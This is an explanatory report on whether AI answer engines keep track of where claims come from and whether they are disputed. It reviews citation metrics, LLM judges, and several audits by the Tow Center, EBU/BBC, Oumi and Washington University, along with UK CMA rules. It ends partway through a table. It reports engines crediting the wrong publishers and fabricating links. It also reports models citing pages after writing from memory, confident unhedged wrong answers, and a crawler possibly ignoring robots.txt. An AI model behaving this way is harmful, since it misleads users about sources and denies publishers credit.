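# Whether AI Answer Engines Preserve the Provenance and Contestability of Claims

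## How an answer engine uses sources and where the record of a claim can be lost

An answer engine, such as Google AI Overviews, ChatGPT search or Perplexity, answers ordinary-language questions in its own prose, usually after searching the web, and links to the pages it cites. A conventional search engine instead returns a list of pages for the user to read. Most answer engines rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer from them.

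Provenance is the record of a claim's source, author, date and later revisions. Contestability is whether people can see what a claim rests on, see that it is disputed, and challenge it with some chance of changing it. A good link helps much more with provenance than with contestability, because an answer can link to the right page and still omit that the page marks the claim as disputed. An answer can also state that "critics disagree" without identifying the critics.

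In an invented example, an online encyclopedia says, "As of 2019, the Ostrel Dam had cut flood damage downstream by about 40 percent", with a footnote and a "disputed" tag. The footnote links to a report by the company that runs the dam. The tag links to a discussion page where two hydrologists estimate the reduction at closer to 15 percent, and the article's edit history shows that an editor lowered the figure from 60 percent. A reader of the encyclopedia can reach all of this in a few clicks. Someone then asks an answer engine whether the dam has reduced flooding.

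### The steps from question to answer

Engines often use a language model to turn the user's words into one or more short queries instead of searching for them as typed. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of a contest at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation programme backed by the US standards agency NIST, used a similar technique to prepare their grading. Language models split each long question into at most ten sub-queries of one to twelve words, and human assessors then checked the lists. A two-sentence question about sport and society became nine fragments such as "Inclusion in sports". Fragments like these keep the topic but drop any doubt the user expressed. In the invented case, the query becomes "Ostrel Dam flood reduction", which favours pages that report a reduction.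 *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of five search systems, cites an experiment in which rephrasing a query without changing its meaning changed both what a RAG system retrieved and how good its answers were.

The engine then retrieves pages, and at this step it can lose the original publisher and the minority view. Huang and colleagues put 11,000 real queries to the systems. The version of GPT with web search cited a median of three sources per answer and took 0.1 percent of its citations from social platforms, compared with 13.4 percent of the links in ordinary Google results. A claim that people contest mainly on forums therefore reaches such an engine without the objections. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes a web collection from which a filter removed about a million near-duplicates out of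 twelve million documents. Such a filter keeps one version of a text, which may not be the first publisher's. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent the same queries repeatedly to Perplexity, SearchGPT and Gemini and found that the cited sources varied substantially from run to run. For the dam, the engine retrieves the encyclopedia article but not its discussion page or edit history, which are at separate addresses.

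A program splits long pages into passages, often before any search takes place, so the engine retrieves passages for the model rather than whole pages. In the collection that Thakur and colleagues used, each passage is a window of ten sentences, and its record holds a title and a body. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a news collection that stores an identifier, the time of the crawl, the text and the web address. Neither format has a field for the author or for revisions. Commercial engines may keep more, but research systems can produce cited answers with only these fields.

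Cutting a document into passages also separates a claim from its caveat. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) notes that cutting removes context needed to interpret a passage correctly. Engineers have partial remedies. In the tests of *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026), adding information from the surrounding text to each passage's numerical representation generally improved search across a collection. That helps the engine find the right passage, but it does not supply the missing caveat to the model that writes the answer. *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking and Hybrid Retrieval* (2026) recommends storing timestamps and authorship with the passages, so that obsolete information does not spread. In the example, the program that extracts the article's text discards the footnote number and the "disputed"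 tag along with menus and buttons, so the model receives the sentence without either marker.

Hedges tend to be lost in the next step, when the engine writes its answer. These are words or phrases that mark a claim as uncertain, such as "may" or "some studies suggest". Huang and colleagues found that tentative words made up 2.5 percent of the text when GPT answered from memory, 1.5 percent when it searched, and 1.0 percent in Google's AI Overviews. Words of certainty fell less steeply, so the answers became more assertive on balance. These figures compare kinds of answers with each other rather than with their source pages, so they do not measure how many hedges the writing step removed. The GPT systems also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

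In a separate analysis, the same study estimated how much of each cited page's content appeared in the answer. In Google's AI Overviews, forum and social pages contributed 22 percentage points less than the other sources cited alongside them, and pages with a negative tone about 14 points less. Software matched the content without a human check, and an under-used page may have been redundant. Still, a forum can appear in the list of sources while its objections are missing from the answer.

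For the dam, the model writes, "The Ostrel Dam has cut flood damage downstream by 40 percent," leaving out the date and the word "about." The engine links to the encyclopedia article, which is the right page, but the dam company's report is now two links away.

In the last step, display, the user sees a small number or a site's name beside the sentence, usually among many others. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) reports a mean of 6.88 citations per prompt for ChatGPT, 12.06 for Google and 16.35 for Perplexity. It also scores how far each cited page seemed to shape the answer, based on the page's position, repetition and overlap in wording. Pages cited by ChatGPT averaged 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and pages cited by the other two averaged about 0.06. The score is a rough proxy, but a long list of links evidently does not tell a reader which page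 an answer depends on. The user sees the dam sentence as a flat assertion with an encyclopedia's name next to it. To learn that the claim is disputed, the user would have to open the article, find the sentence and notice the tag.

### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

Engines attach citations in two ways. In generation-time citation, the model writes each sentence and its citation marker in one pass. In post-hoc citation, the model drafts the text first, and a second pass looks for sources that fit. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of each kind on four datasets. Post-hoc methods generally supplied more of the expected citations. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, they supplied 74 percent, against 27 percent for generation-time methods, but the generation-time methods scored higher on citation correctness, at 94 percent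 against 75. The paper recommends post-hoc citation for most high-stakes uses because it leaves fewer claims without a source.

That advice judges a citation from the reader's side, by whether the page supports the sentence. Provenance also requires that the claim came from that page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write the sentence from memory and then cite any retrieved page that agrees. The citation is correct, but the claim did not come from that page. Post-hoc citations fail the causal condition by design, and generation-time citations may fail it too. Nelson Liu of Stanford University, whose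 audit appears below, told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that it was unclear how often engines rely on what they retrieved.

Wallat and colleagues tested for this with Command R+, a model built for RAG. They took a few words from an answer, appended them to a passage that did not support the claim, and ran the question again. When the model repeated the original statement, it cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time if the passage was random and 57 percent of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited.

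Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model and added a control run without the planted words. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available. This happened to 14.0, 14.8 and 9.1 percent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and to 2.9 percent on a set based on web pages. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they started from.

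The gap between 57 and 14 percent is probably partly due to the different models and counting rules, so neither figure is a rate for answer engines in general. The experiments do show that even when a link works and the page supports the sentence, the link is weak evidence of where the sentence came from. If the sentence came from the model's memory, it has no author or date to show, and correcting the cited page may not change it.

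### Citation recall and citation precision

Most audits leave that causal question aside and ask whether the cited pages support the text. They use two measures, which Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) define in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*:

Citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need a source

Citation precision = (F + P) ÷ N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their statement. P is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Liu and colleagues hold that every statement about the outside world, even an obvious one, needs a source. They exclude only such things as the system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

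Take an answer of five statements and four citations about the invented dam:

| Statement | Citations | What the cited pages support |
|---|---|---|
| The dam has cut flood damage by 40 percent. | one | all of it |
| It opened in 1987 and supplies three towns. | two | one page gives the year, the other the towns |
| It cost twice its original budget. | one | nothing |
| It is the tallest dam in the region. | none | – |
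| A second dam will open upstream. | none | – |

The pages fully support two of the five statements, so recall is 2/5, or 40 percent. F is 1, P is 2 and N is 4, so precision is (1 + 2)/4, or 75 percent. The flood sentence scores perfectly on both measures, although the answer dropped the claim's date and any mention that it is disputed. Recall and precision therefore measure part of provenance but very little of contestability.

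Two audits can also report different rates for the same answer, without either making a mistake, because their grading rules differ. The TREC track that Upadhyay and colleagues describe grades only the first citation of each sentence and gives half a point for partial support. Under those rules the same answer scores 1.5/3, or 50 percent, for precision and 1.5/5, or 30 percent, for recall. Lawrie and colleagues count a sentence as supported only if each page it cites fully supports it on its own, so the sentence about the opening year and the towns would fail.

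### The first large audit

Liu and colleagues carried out the first large audit of this kind in early 2023, on Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They sent each engine 1,450 queries, including past Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Thirty-four trained crowd workers read the answers and the cited pages. They judged whether each statement could fairly begin with "according to the cited pages". Three workers rated each of 250 sampled answers, and pairs of them agreed more than 82 percent of the time.

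On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of statements (citation recall), and 74.5 percent of citations supported the statement they accompanied (citation precision). Recall was 68.7 percent for Perplexity, 67.6 for NeevaAI, 58.7 for Bing Chat and 11.1 for YouChat. Without YouChat, the mean would have been 65 percent. The workers rated the answers 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness. Engines with more precise citations scored lower on usefulness, with a correlation of −0.96, but this is based on only four averages, one per engine. The paper attributes the lower scores to precise engines copying closely from their sources even when the copied text did not answer the question.

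These figures describe products of early 2023 and are weak evidence about today's. The study now matters mainly for its method, and the paper clearly states the limits. Verifiability is not the same as truth, since a page can support a false statement and an unsupported statement can be true. The study also scored whole sentences, although one sentence can contain several claims.

### Atomic claims and language models as judges

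Later audits often split answers into atomic claims, the smallest pieces that can be checked separately. "It opened in 1987 and supplies three towns" becomes two claims. If a page confirms only the year, Liu's rule counts the whole sentence as unsupported, while the atomic method counts one of the two claims as supported. Finer splitting therefore tends to raise the measured support rate when sentences are partly right. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to split answers and got about 16 claims per answer, but they did not have people check the results. Splitting can also remove a claim's attribution. "The company says the dam cut damage by 40 percent" can become "the dam cut damage by 40 percent", and a checker would then look for support for the wrong claim.

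Checking thousands of claims by hand takes a lot of labor, so many audits use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a page supports a claim. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with NIST's human assessors on 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage. The two gave the same grade, out of three possible, 56 percent of the time. The humans found no support in 2,338 pairs (35 percent) and GPT-4o in 1,211 (18 percent). Another person re-examined a sample of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4o more often than with the first assessor, so the difference can't be put down simply to leniency by the model. Some assessors had evidently missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage. The competing systems ranked in much the same order under human and GPT-4o grading, so a judge of this quality is more useful for comparing systems than for stating the absolute rate of supported claims.

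Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out how a judge's errors move a measured rate. Sensitivity is the share of truly supported claims that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. On average:

Measured rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, an engine whose true rate is 50 percent scores 60, because the judge accepts many unsupported claims. An engine at 90 percent scores 84, because the judge now has few bad claims to accept and many good ones to reject by mistake. The error changes sign at 75 percent. A judge like this makes weak engines look better and strong ones worse, and so narrows the gap between them. Researchers who have measured the judge against human labels can run the formula backwards and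 recover the true rate:

True rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Comparisons between systems can also mislead if the judge treats their styles differently. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example where a new system is 2 points better than the old one, but the judge is 3 points less sensitive to its outputs, so the new system appears a quarter of a point worse. Checking more answers does not help, because the judge repeats the same error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks researchers to say whether their scores are raw or corrected, and to report the judge's error rates and the uncertainty around the result. If an audit gives a support rate without these details, readers cannot tell how much of it reflects the engine and how much reflects the judge.

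## News stories: whether the engine names the original publisher

A link to a copy of a news article can score perfectly on citation precision because the copy has the same words as the original, even though the reader sees the wrong publisher's name. With news, researchers can test whether an engine identifies the original source separately from whether the cited page supports the claim, because most articles have one original publisher, date and address to check against.

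### The Tow Center's excerpt test

The best-known test of this kind is *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025 by researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. They picked ten articles at random from each of 20 news publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, and asked each tool for the article's headline, original publisher, publication date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and its paid version Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and xAI's Grok 2 and Grok 3. The researchers graded each response by hand on whether it had the right article, publisher and link.

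Together, the tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37 percent, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94 percent. With 200 queries, sampling error alone could move Perplexity's rate about seven points either way, much less than the 57-point gap between the two tools.

Most of the wrong answers contained no hedge. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Copilot was the only tool that declined more questions than it answered.

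The paid versions, Perplexity Pro at $20 a month and Grok 3 at $40, got more answers right than the free Perplexity and Grok 2, but also more wrong. This is possible because a tool can also decline to answer. Suppose a free tool gets 60 of 200 questions right, gets 80 wrong and declines the other 60. A paid version that answers everything might get 80 right and 120 wrong. Its user would receive 20 more correct attributions but also 40 more false ones, all in the same confident tone.

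Some tools named the right article but failed to link to it. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's responses cited a fabricated or broken URL. Grok 2 tended to link to a publisher's home page instead of the article. DeepSeek credited excerpts to the wrong source 115 times out of 200.

### Syndicated copies, blocked crawlers and licensing deals

News publishers often let portals such as Yahoo News and AOL republish their articles, and other sites copy them without permission. An engine that finds a copy first can cite it instead of the original. Perplexity had a partnership with the *Texas Tribune*, yet Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions for three of the ten *Tribune* excerpts, and the free version cited an unofficial copy for one.

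Copies also weaken the main tool publishers have for keeping their work out of AI answers. A publisher can use a file on its site called robots.txt to list the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) it wants to keep out. The file covers only that site and has no legal force. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a *USA Today* article from Yahoo News. A publisher that blocks a crawler may therefore lose the link and the credit while its reporting still appears in answers under another site's name.

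The researchers also found signs that blocked articles reached some engines by other routes. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts whose publishers had blocked its crawler. The free version identified all ten from *National Geographic*, which had put the articles behind a paywall and blocked Perplexity. The software developer Robb Knight and *Wired* had reported the year before that Perplexity ignored robots.txt, and the Tow researchers thought it might have done so again. They acknowledged that an engine can also learn about a blocked article from other pages that quote or discuss it. They examined only the engines' answers, so they could not tell these explanations apart. A publisher's server logs would be better evidence. Neither *National Geographic* nor Perplexity replied to the researchers.

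Allowing an engine's crawler did not guarantee correct credit either. No publisher in the sample blocked Copilot, probably because it shares a crawler with Microsoft's search engine Bing, and blocking it would also remove the publisher from Bing. Copilot still declined to answer more often than any other tool. Google lets publishers control Gemini's access separately, and ten of the 20 publishers allowed it, but Gemini gave only one completely correct response in the whole test.

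Licensing deals made no consistent difference. *Time* had agreements with both OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers the tools identified best. Hearst, which owns the *San Francisco Chronicle*, also had a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of ten *Chronicle* excerpts and did not link to the article. Mark Howard, *Time*'s chief operating officer, told the researchers that the AI companies intended to surface its articles accurately but had not promised complete accuracy.

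The Tow Center asked all the companies for comment. Only OpenAI and Microsoft answered, and neither addressed the findings. OpenAI wrote that it helps 400 million weekly users find content through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution", and that it had worked with partners to make citations more accurate. Microsoft wrote that it respects robots.txt.

The test measures whether a tool can trace a quoted passage to its origin. Few people use an answer engine this way, as the researchers acknowledged. For an ordinary question, the engine has the addresses of the pages it retrieved, so it may name their publishers more accurately than it names the publisher of a pasted paragraph. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how often everyday answers name the wrong publisher.

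The researchers also used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. This ensured that the task was possible, but it also guaranteed Google a perfect score, so the test cannot show how much worse the tools are than conventional search in general. The researchers ran each query only once, although they expected a second run to give different answers.

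### The broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC instead took the 30 core questions for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025) from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some broadcasters added questions on local stories. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI crawlers, but they lifted the blocks while they collected answers.

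Then 271 journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 to the local ones, without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, whether it added opinions of its own, and whether it gave enough context. On each criterion they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

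Forty-five percent of the core answers had at least one significant issue, and 81 percent had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant issue, at 31 percent, ahead of accuracy at 20 percent. The sourcing category covers claims that the cited page does not contain, answers without links, and false or uncheckable statements about where information came from.

| Share of answers with significant issues | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | All four |
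|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 31% |
| Context | 23% | 10% | 10% | 13% | 14% |
| Direct quotes (of answers that had any) | 4% | 11% | 11% | 20% | 12% |

Gemini accounted for more than half of the serious sourcing problems. The rate for the other three products together was 18 percent, so the 31 percent average doesn't describe any of the four well. All four had similar rates of accuracy problems, between 18 and 22 percent.

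Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 percent of its answers. In 54 percent it made a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to check, typically a phrase such as "according to Radio France" with no link or with a link to a different source. No other assistant did this in more than 4 percent of answers. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini credited several statements to CBC News, but none of the five sources it listed were from CBC.

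The wording of the prompt may have caused some of these failures. The EBU suggests that Gemini responded to the request for a broadcaster's sources "in form (words) only", by mentioning the broadcaster's name without using its pages. People seldom open a question with such a request, so 72 percent probably overestimates Gemini's rate of sourcing failures in ordinary use at the time. The prompt is less likely to explain the missing links.

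Other answers attributed a view to a real broadcaster that had only reported it or had never expressed it. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of wildfire risk that came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Perplexity concluded that, according to the Georgian broadcaster GPB, Elon Musk did not give a Nazi salute, but GPB had published nothing on the question. These errors damage contestability as well as provenance, because a reader who wanted to dispute the claim would contact the wrong organisation.

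Assistants also cited pages that summarise original reporting instead of the reporting itself. Radio-Canada counted 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers to its questions, and 58 percent were Wikipedia pages. Radio-Canada's parent company is one of several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright, which the EBU thinks may explain the pattern. Wikipedia draws on news reports, so citing it puts the original publisher at least one step further from the reader. In its answer to Radio France about the Musk salute, Gemini cited a Wikipedia page, without a link, for a claim about Musk's appeal to extremist groups. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*.

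The broadcasters were well placed to spot this kind of error, since a journalist at SVT knows what SVT has published. But they also had an interest in the outcome, because they were judging how other companies used their work, and the EBU used the results to call for regulation and for more prominent links to its members. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism among the four but did not remove that interest. Project teams checked the evidence for every significant issue, which could remove unfair marks but not find problems the journalists had missed. The report gives no figure for how often two journalists agreed on the same answer. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 to 67 percent across broadcasters, which each graded about 120 answers, and the EBU expects that differences in grading explain part of that range. The journalists did not rate ordinary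 search results or news articles by the same standard, so the study cannot show whether people who use an assistant are worse informed than people who read the first page of search results.

### Change since the BBC's first round

The BBC had run a similar test on its own, using answers from December 2024, which allows a limited comparison. Among answers that BBC journalists rated, the share with a significant issue fell from 51 percent of 362 to 37 percent of 237, and the share with serious accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 percent. The share with significant sourcing problems fell from 27 to 10 percent for Copilot and ended between 10 and 15 percent for ChatGPT and Perplexity. It stayed at about 47 percent for Gemini, although nearly all of Gemini's answers to the BBC now included a link.

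The BBC used business or paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which would tend to hide improvement. But the second round's questions had to be settled further in advance, so fewer of them concerned developing stories, which assistants handle badly. This would tend to exaggerate improvement. The 14-point fall is larger than chance would normally produce in samples of this size, but it is hard to say how much of it came from better products.

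Assistants also refused fewer questions, down from 3 percent in the first round to 0.5 percent in the second. As in the Tow test, fewer refusals mean more chances to give a wrong attribution.

The EBU report includes no response from the four companies. It came with a toolkit for developers on what a good answer to a news question looks like.

AI companies have since replaced the models of early and mid-2025, so none of these percentages describes today's products. ChatGPT had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 before the EBU published its results, and newer generations have followed. No one appears to have repeated either test on 2026 models, so it is an open question whether engines now credit the original publisher more reliably than in 2025. Recent audits focus on other problems. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that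 get facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so lend some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a new benchmark by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, concerns chatbots' overconfidence. Some causes of missing credit have little to do with the model. Syndicated copies are still on the web, and a better model does not help if retrieval returns only the copy.

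### What regulators require

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest on attribution. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which under a 2024 law allows it to set rules for how the company behaves. It imposed the first such rule on 3 June 2026 and explained it in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Google must take reasonable steps to credit publishers' content clearly and accurately in AI search features, and must give users a clear way to reach it. It must also let publishers keep their pages out of those features without losing their place in ordinary search results, and give them data on how users engage with their content in the features, including click-through rates.

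The attribution duty changed between the draft and the final text. The draft required "sufficient" attribution, and its guidance referred to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Many publishers wanted a stronger rule, such as "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard. Google replied that it already had good reason to credit sources, and that the rule might worsen its answers and bring publishers fewer clicks. It also argued that it is hard to determine which pages contributed significantly, so it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable ones.

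The CMA kept the duty, replaced "sufficient" with "clearly" and "accurately", and dropped the reference to significant contribution because of the technical difficulty. Experiments on planted words by Wallat and colleagues showed that this difficulty is real, but the deleted phrase was the part of the draft that tied links to the pages an answer depended on. The final text also lets Google weigh attribution against user experience, "design aesthetics" and the diversity of sources, which gives it considerable discretion.

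The CMA also dropped a proposal to require Google to provide measurements of how factual its AI answers are. Google said the figures would expose sensitive information to rivals and be of no use to publishers. The CMA agreed that disclosure by Google alone could put the company at a disadvantage, and added that it had seen no evidence that Google's answers were less factual than its competitors'. Google must instead publish an explanation. According to the CMA's summary for publishers, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), this must cover how Google selects content for attribution, monitors accuracy and approaches factuality, and how publishers can report a missing or wrong credit. The CMA declined to require a dedicated complaints process, which it considered too onerous for an index of billions of websites.

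The CMA's rule would not have covered most of what the 2025 tests found, because its attribution duty applies only to AI features inside Google Search, such as AI Overviews and AI Mode. The Tow Center did not test those features, and the EBU left out AI Overviews because Google often showed none for news questions. The rule does not cover ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity or Grok. Its opt-out covers the separate Gemini assistant, 72 percent of whose answers had significant sourcing problems in the EBU test, but its attribution duty does not. The CMA also defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, which would include a portal that republishes other people's articles. A clear link to the Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* story would therefore seem to comply.

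Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, and has three more months to build the control that lets publishers withhold single pages. It was rolling out parts of the opt-out by August. *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reported on 2 November that Google had nothing to announce about the data for publishers. The deadline passed two days ago, and it is not yet publicly clear whether Google met it. The CMA will rely on Google's periodic compliance reports and can demand evidence if they are not enough.

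In September 2026 the CMA revised a second proposal, for a screen on which Android and Chrome users choose their search service. Rijo (2026), in *CMA would put AI assistants on a 12-slot Google choice screen*, reported that the new version adds AI assistants and requires clear attribution of publisher sources. If that requirement binds the assistants on the screen, it would extend UK attribution rules beyond Google for the first time. The consultation has closed, and the CMA published the responses on 26 October and is still analysing them (CMA, *Google's general search services*, 2026).

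The European Commission has not yet set a rule on attribution, but in 2025 it opened a competition case on whether Google's use of online content for AI is anticompetitive. Google announced its publisher opt-out in June 2026, when the British order came, and Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that it will offer the controls worldwide. The Commission then asked publishers whether the opt-out was useful to them, with answers due on 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). In October five French publisher groups added evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July. Fines in the case can reach 10 percent of Google's global annual revenue, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*. A French press association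 has separately asked France's competition authority to make Google pay publishers for AI Overviews. Stanciuc (2026) compares this demand with a July ruling against Meta in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*. Payment would not by itself require Google to name the original publisher in an answer.

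## Google AI Overviews: two audits that reached different rates

Two audits in early 2026 tested AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its ordinary search results. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit by the AI start-up Oumi for *The New York Times*, in which the cited passages failed to support a third of the claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a study from Washington University in St. Louis, reports the same failure for one claim in nine. The two teams collected their answers within about two months of each other, so the difference probably comes more from their methods than from any change in the product.

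### How Google describes the grounding of Overviews

The fullest account is Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). Overviews combine a customised version of Gemini, Google's language model, with the ranking systems of ordinary search and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts. Google writes that it designed Overviews to show only information supported by high-quality web results, and that they therefore generally don't "hallucinate" as other AI products might. It claims a higher bar for "Your Money or Your Life" queries, where the quality of information is critical. It also tries to avoid showing Overviews for highly sensitive topics, breaking news, and odd queries on which the web has little good material. In a May 2024 blog post, *AI Overviews*, Google attributed most of the remaining errors to causes other than hallucination, such as misread queries.

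Google's *AI features and your website* adds that the system may run several related searches on parts of a question, which Google calls "query fan-out", and that it finds more supporting pages while the model is writing. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns users that Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises them to open the links and try other wordings of their question.

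### Oumi's test with known answers

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI built to test language models. Ortiz (2026) explains in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that each question had to have one indisputable answer that does not change over time, and had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 answer incorrectly.

Oumi's program entered each question into Google, expanded the Overview, took a screenshot and converted it to text. Most links in an Overview lead to a specific passage on a page, and the program copied those passages. Oumi then used GPT-5 to judge whether the Overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the passages supported what the Overview said.

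Correctness concerns only the question asked, while support concerns every claim in the answer. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an Overview that gave Dick Drago's age at death correctly but got the date of death wrong. If the question was about his age, that answer counts as correct despite the wrong date.

In February 2026, when Gemini 3 was writing the harder answers, Oumi could assess 1,609 Overviews. Of these, 91 percent were correct, but only 39 percent (630) were correct and fully supported. Another 52 percent (842) were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim. The cited passages supported 67 percent of the 4,876 claims.

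Nearly nine in ten of the unsupported claims were in answers that got the question right. Missing support is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong, but it keeps readers from finding out, a problem Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, raised when he asked, "How can you check?" The *Times* article, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), gives an example. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the Overview answered 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. It linked to a Facebook post that didn't mention the date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A correct answer with links like these would look the same to the reader.

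Such answers also fit Wallat and colleagues' laboratory finding that a model could write a statement from memory and then attach a retrieved page to it. Oumi's data cannot show how often this happens in Overviews, because Google does not reveal what text its model receives.

### Shares of all answers, reported as shares of correct answers

Oumi had run the same test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 was writing the answers. For a fair comparison it kept only the 158 questions for which it had a usable Overview in both rounds:

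| Share of all 158 answers | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with an unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Each column adds up to 100 percent, so the 37 and 56 are shares of all the answers. The *Times* reported them as shares of the *correct* answers, and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* and Search Engine Land repeated the error. As shares of the correct answers, the figures would be 42 percent (37/89) and 60 percent (56/94). The error makes Google look slightly better than Oumi's figures do, but the direction of the change is the same. The newspaper's statement that more than half of accurate answers lacked full support is true either way.

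The comparison is small, but a rise from 37 to 56 percent in 158 answers is more than chance would normally produce. Accuracy on the same questions rose from 89 to 94 percent, a gain of about eight answers that could be due to chance. The *Times* reported a rise from 85 to 91 percent on the wider set, which is better evidence that accuracy improved.

The reason support fell is less clear. Webb suggests that models which reason at length may invent more. Longer answers would also lower support, since each extra claim could be unsupported, but Webb does not give the number of claims per answer for the two models. Google may also have changed which passages its links point to.

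### Washington University's test with trending searches

Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues collected the trending queries that Google publishes for the United States in 19 categories and submitted them from a fresh browser each time. Of 55,393 queries, 7,583 (13.7 percent) produced an Overview. The rate was 64.7 percent for queries phrased as questions and 9.5 percent for the others.

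The researchers downloaded the pages that each Overview cited. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, split the Overviews into atomic claims, and then compared each claim with the text of all the cited pages. The instructions told it to keep attributions such as "John Smith said", which guards against the loss of attribution that splitting can cause. It sorted 98,020 claims into five groups:

| Judgement | Share | Example |
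|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*; a cited page says so. |
| Vaguely supported | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m.; a cited page gives that time for 2025. |
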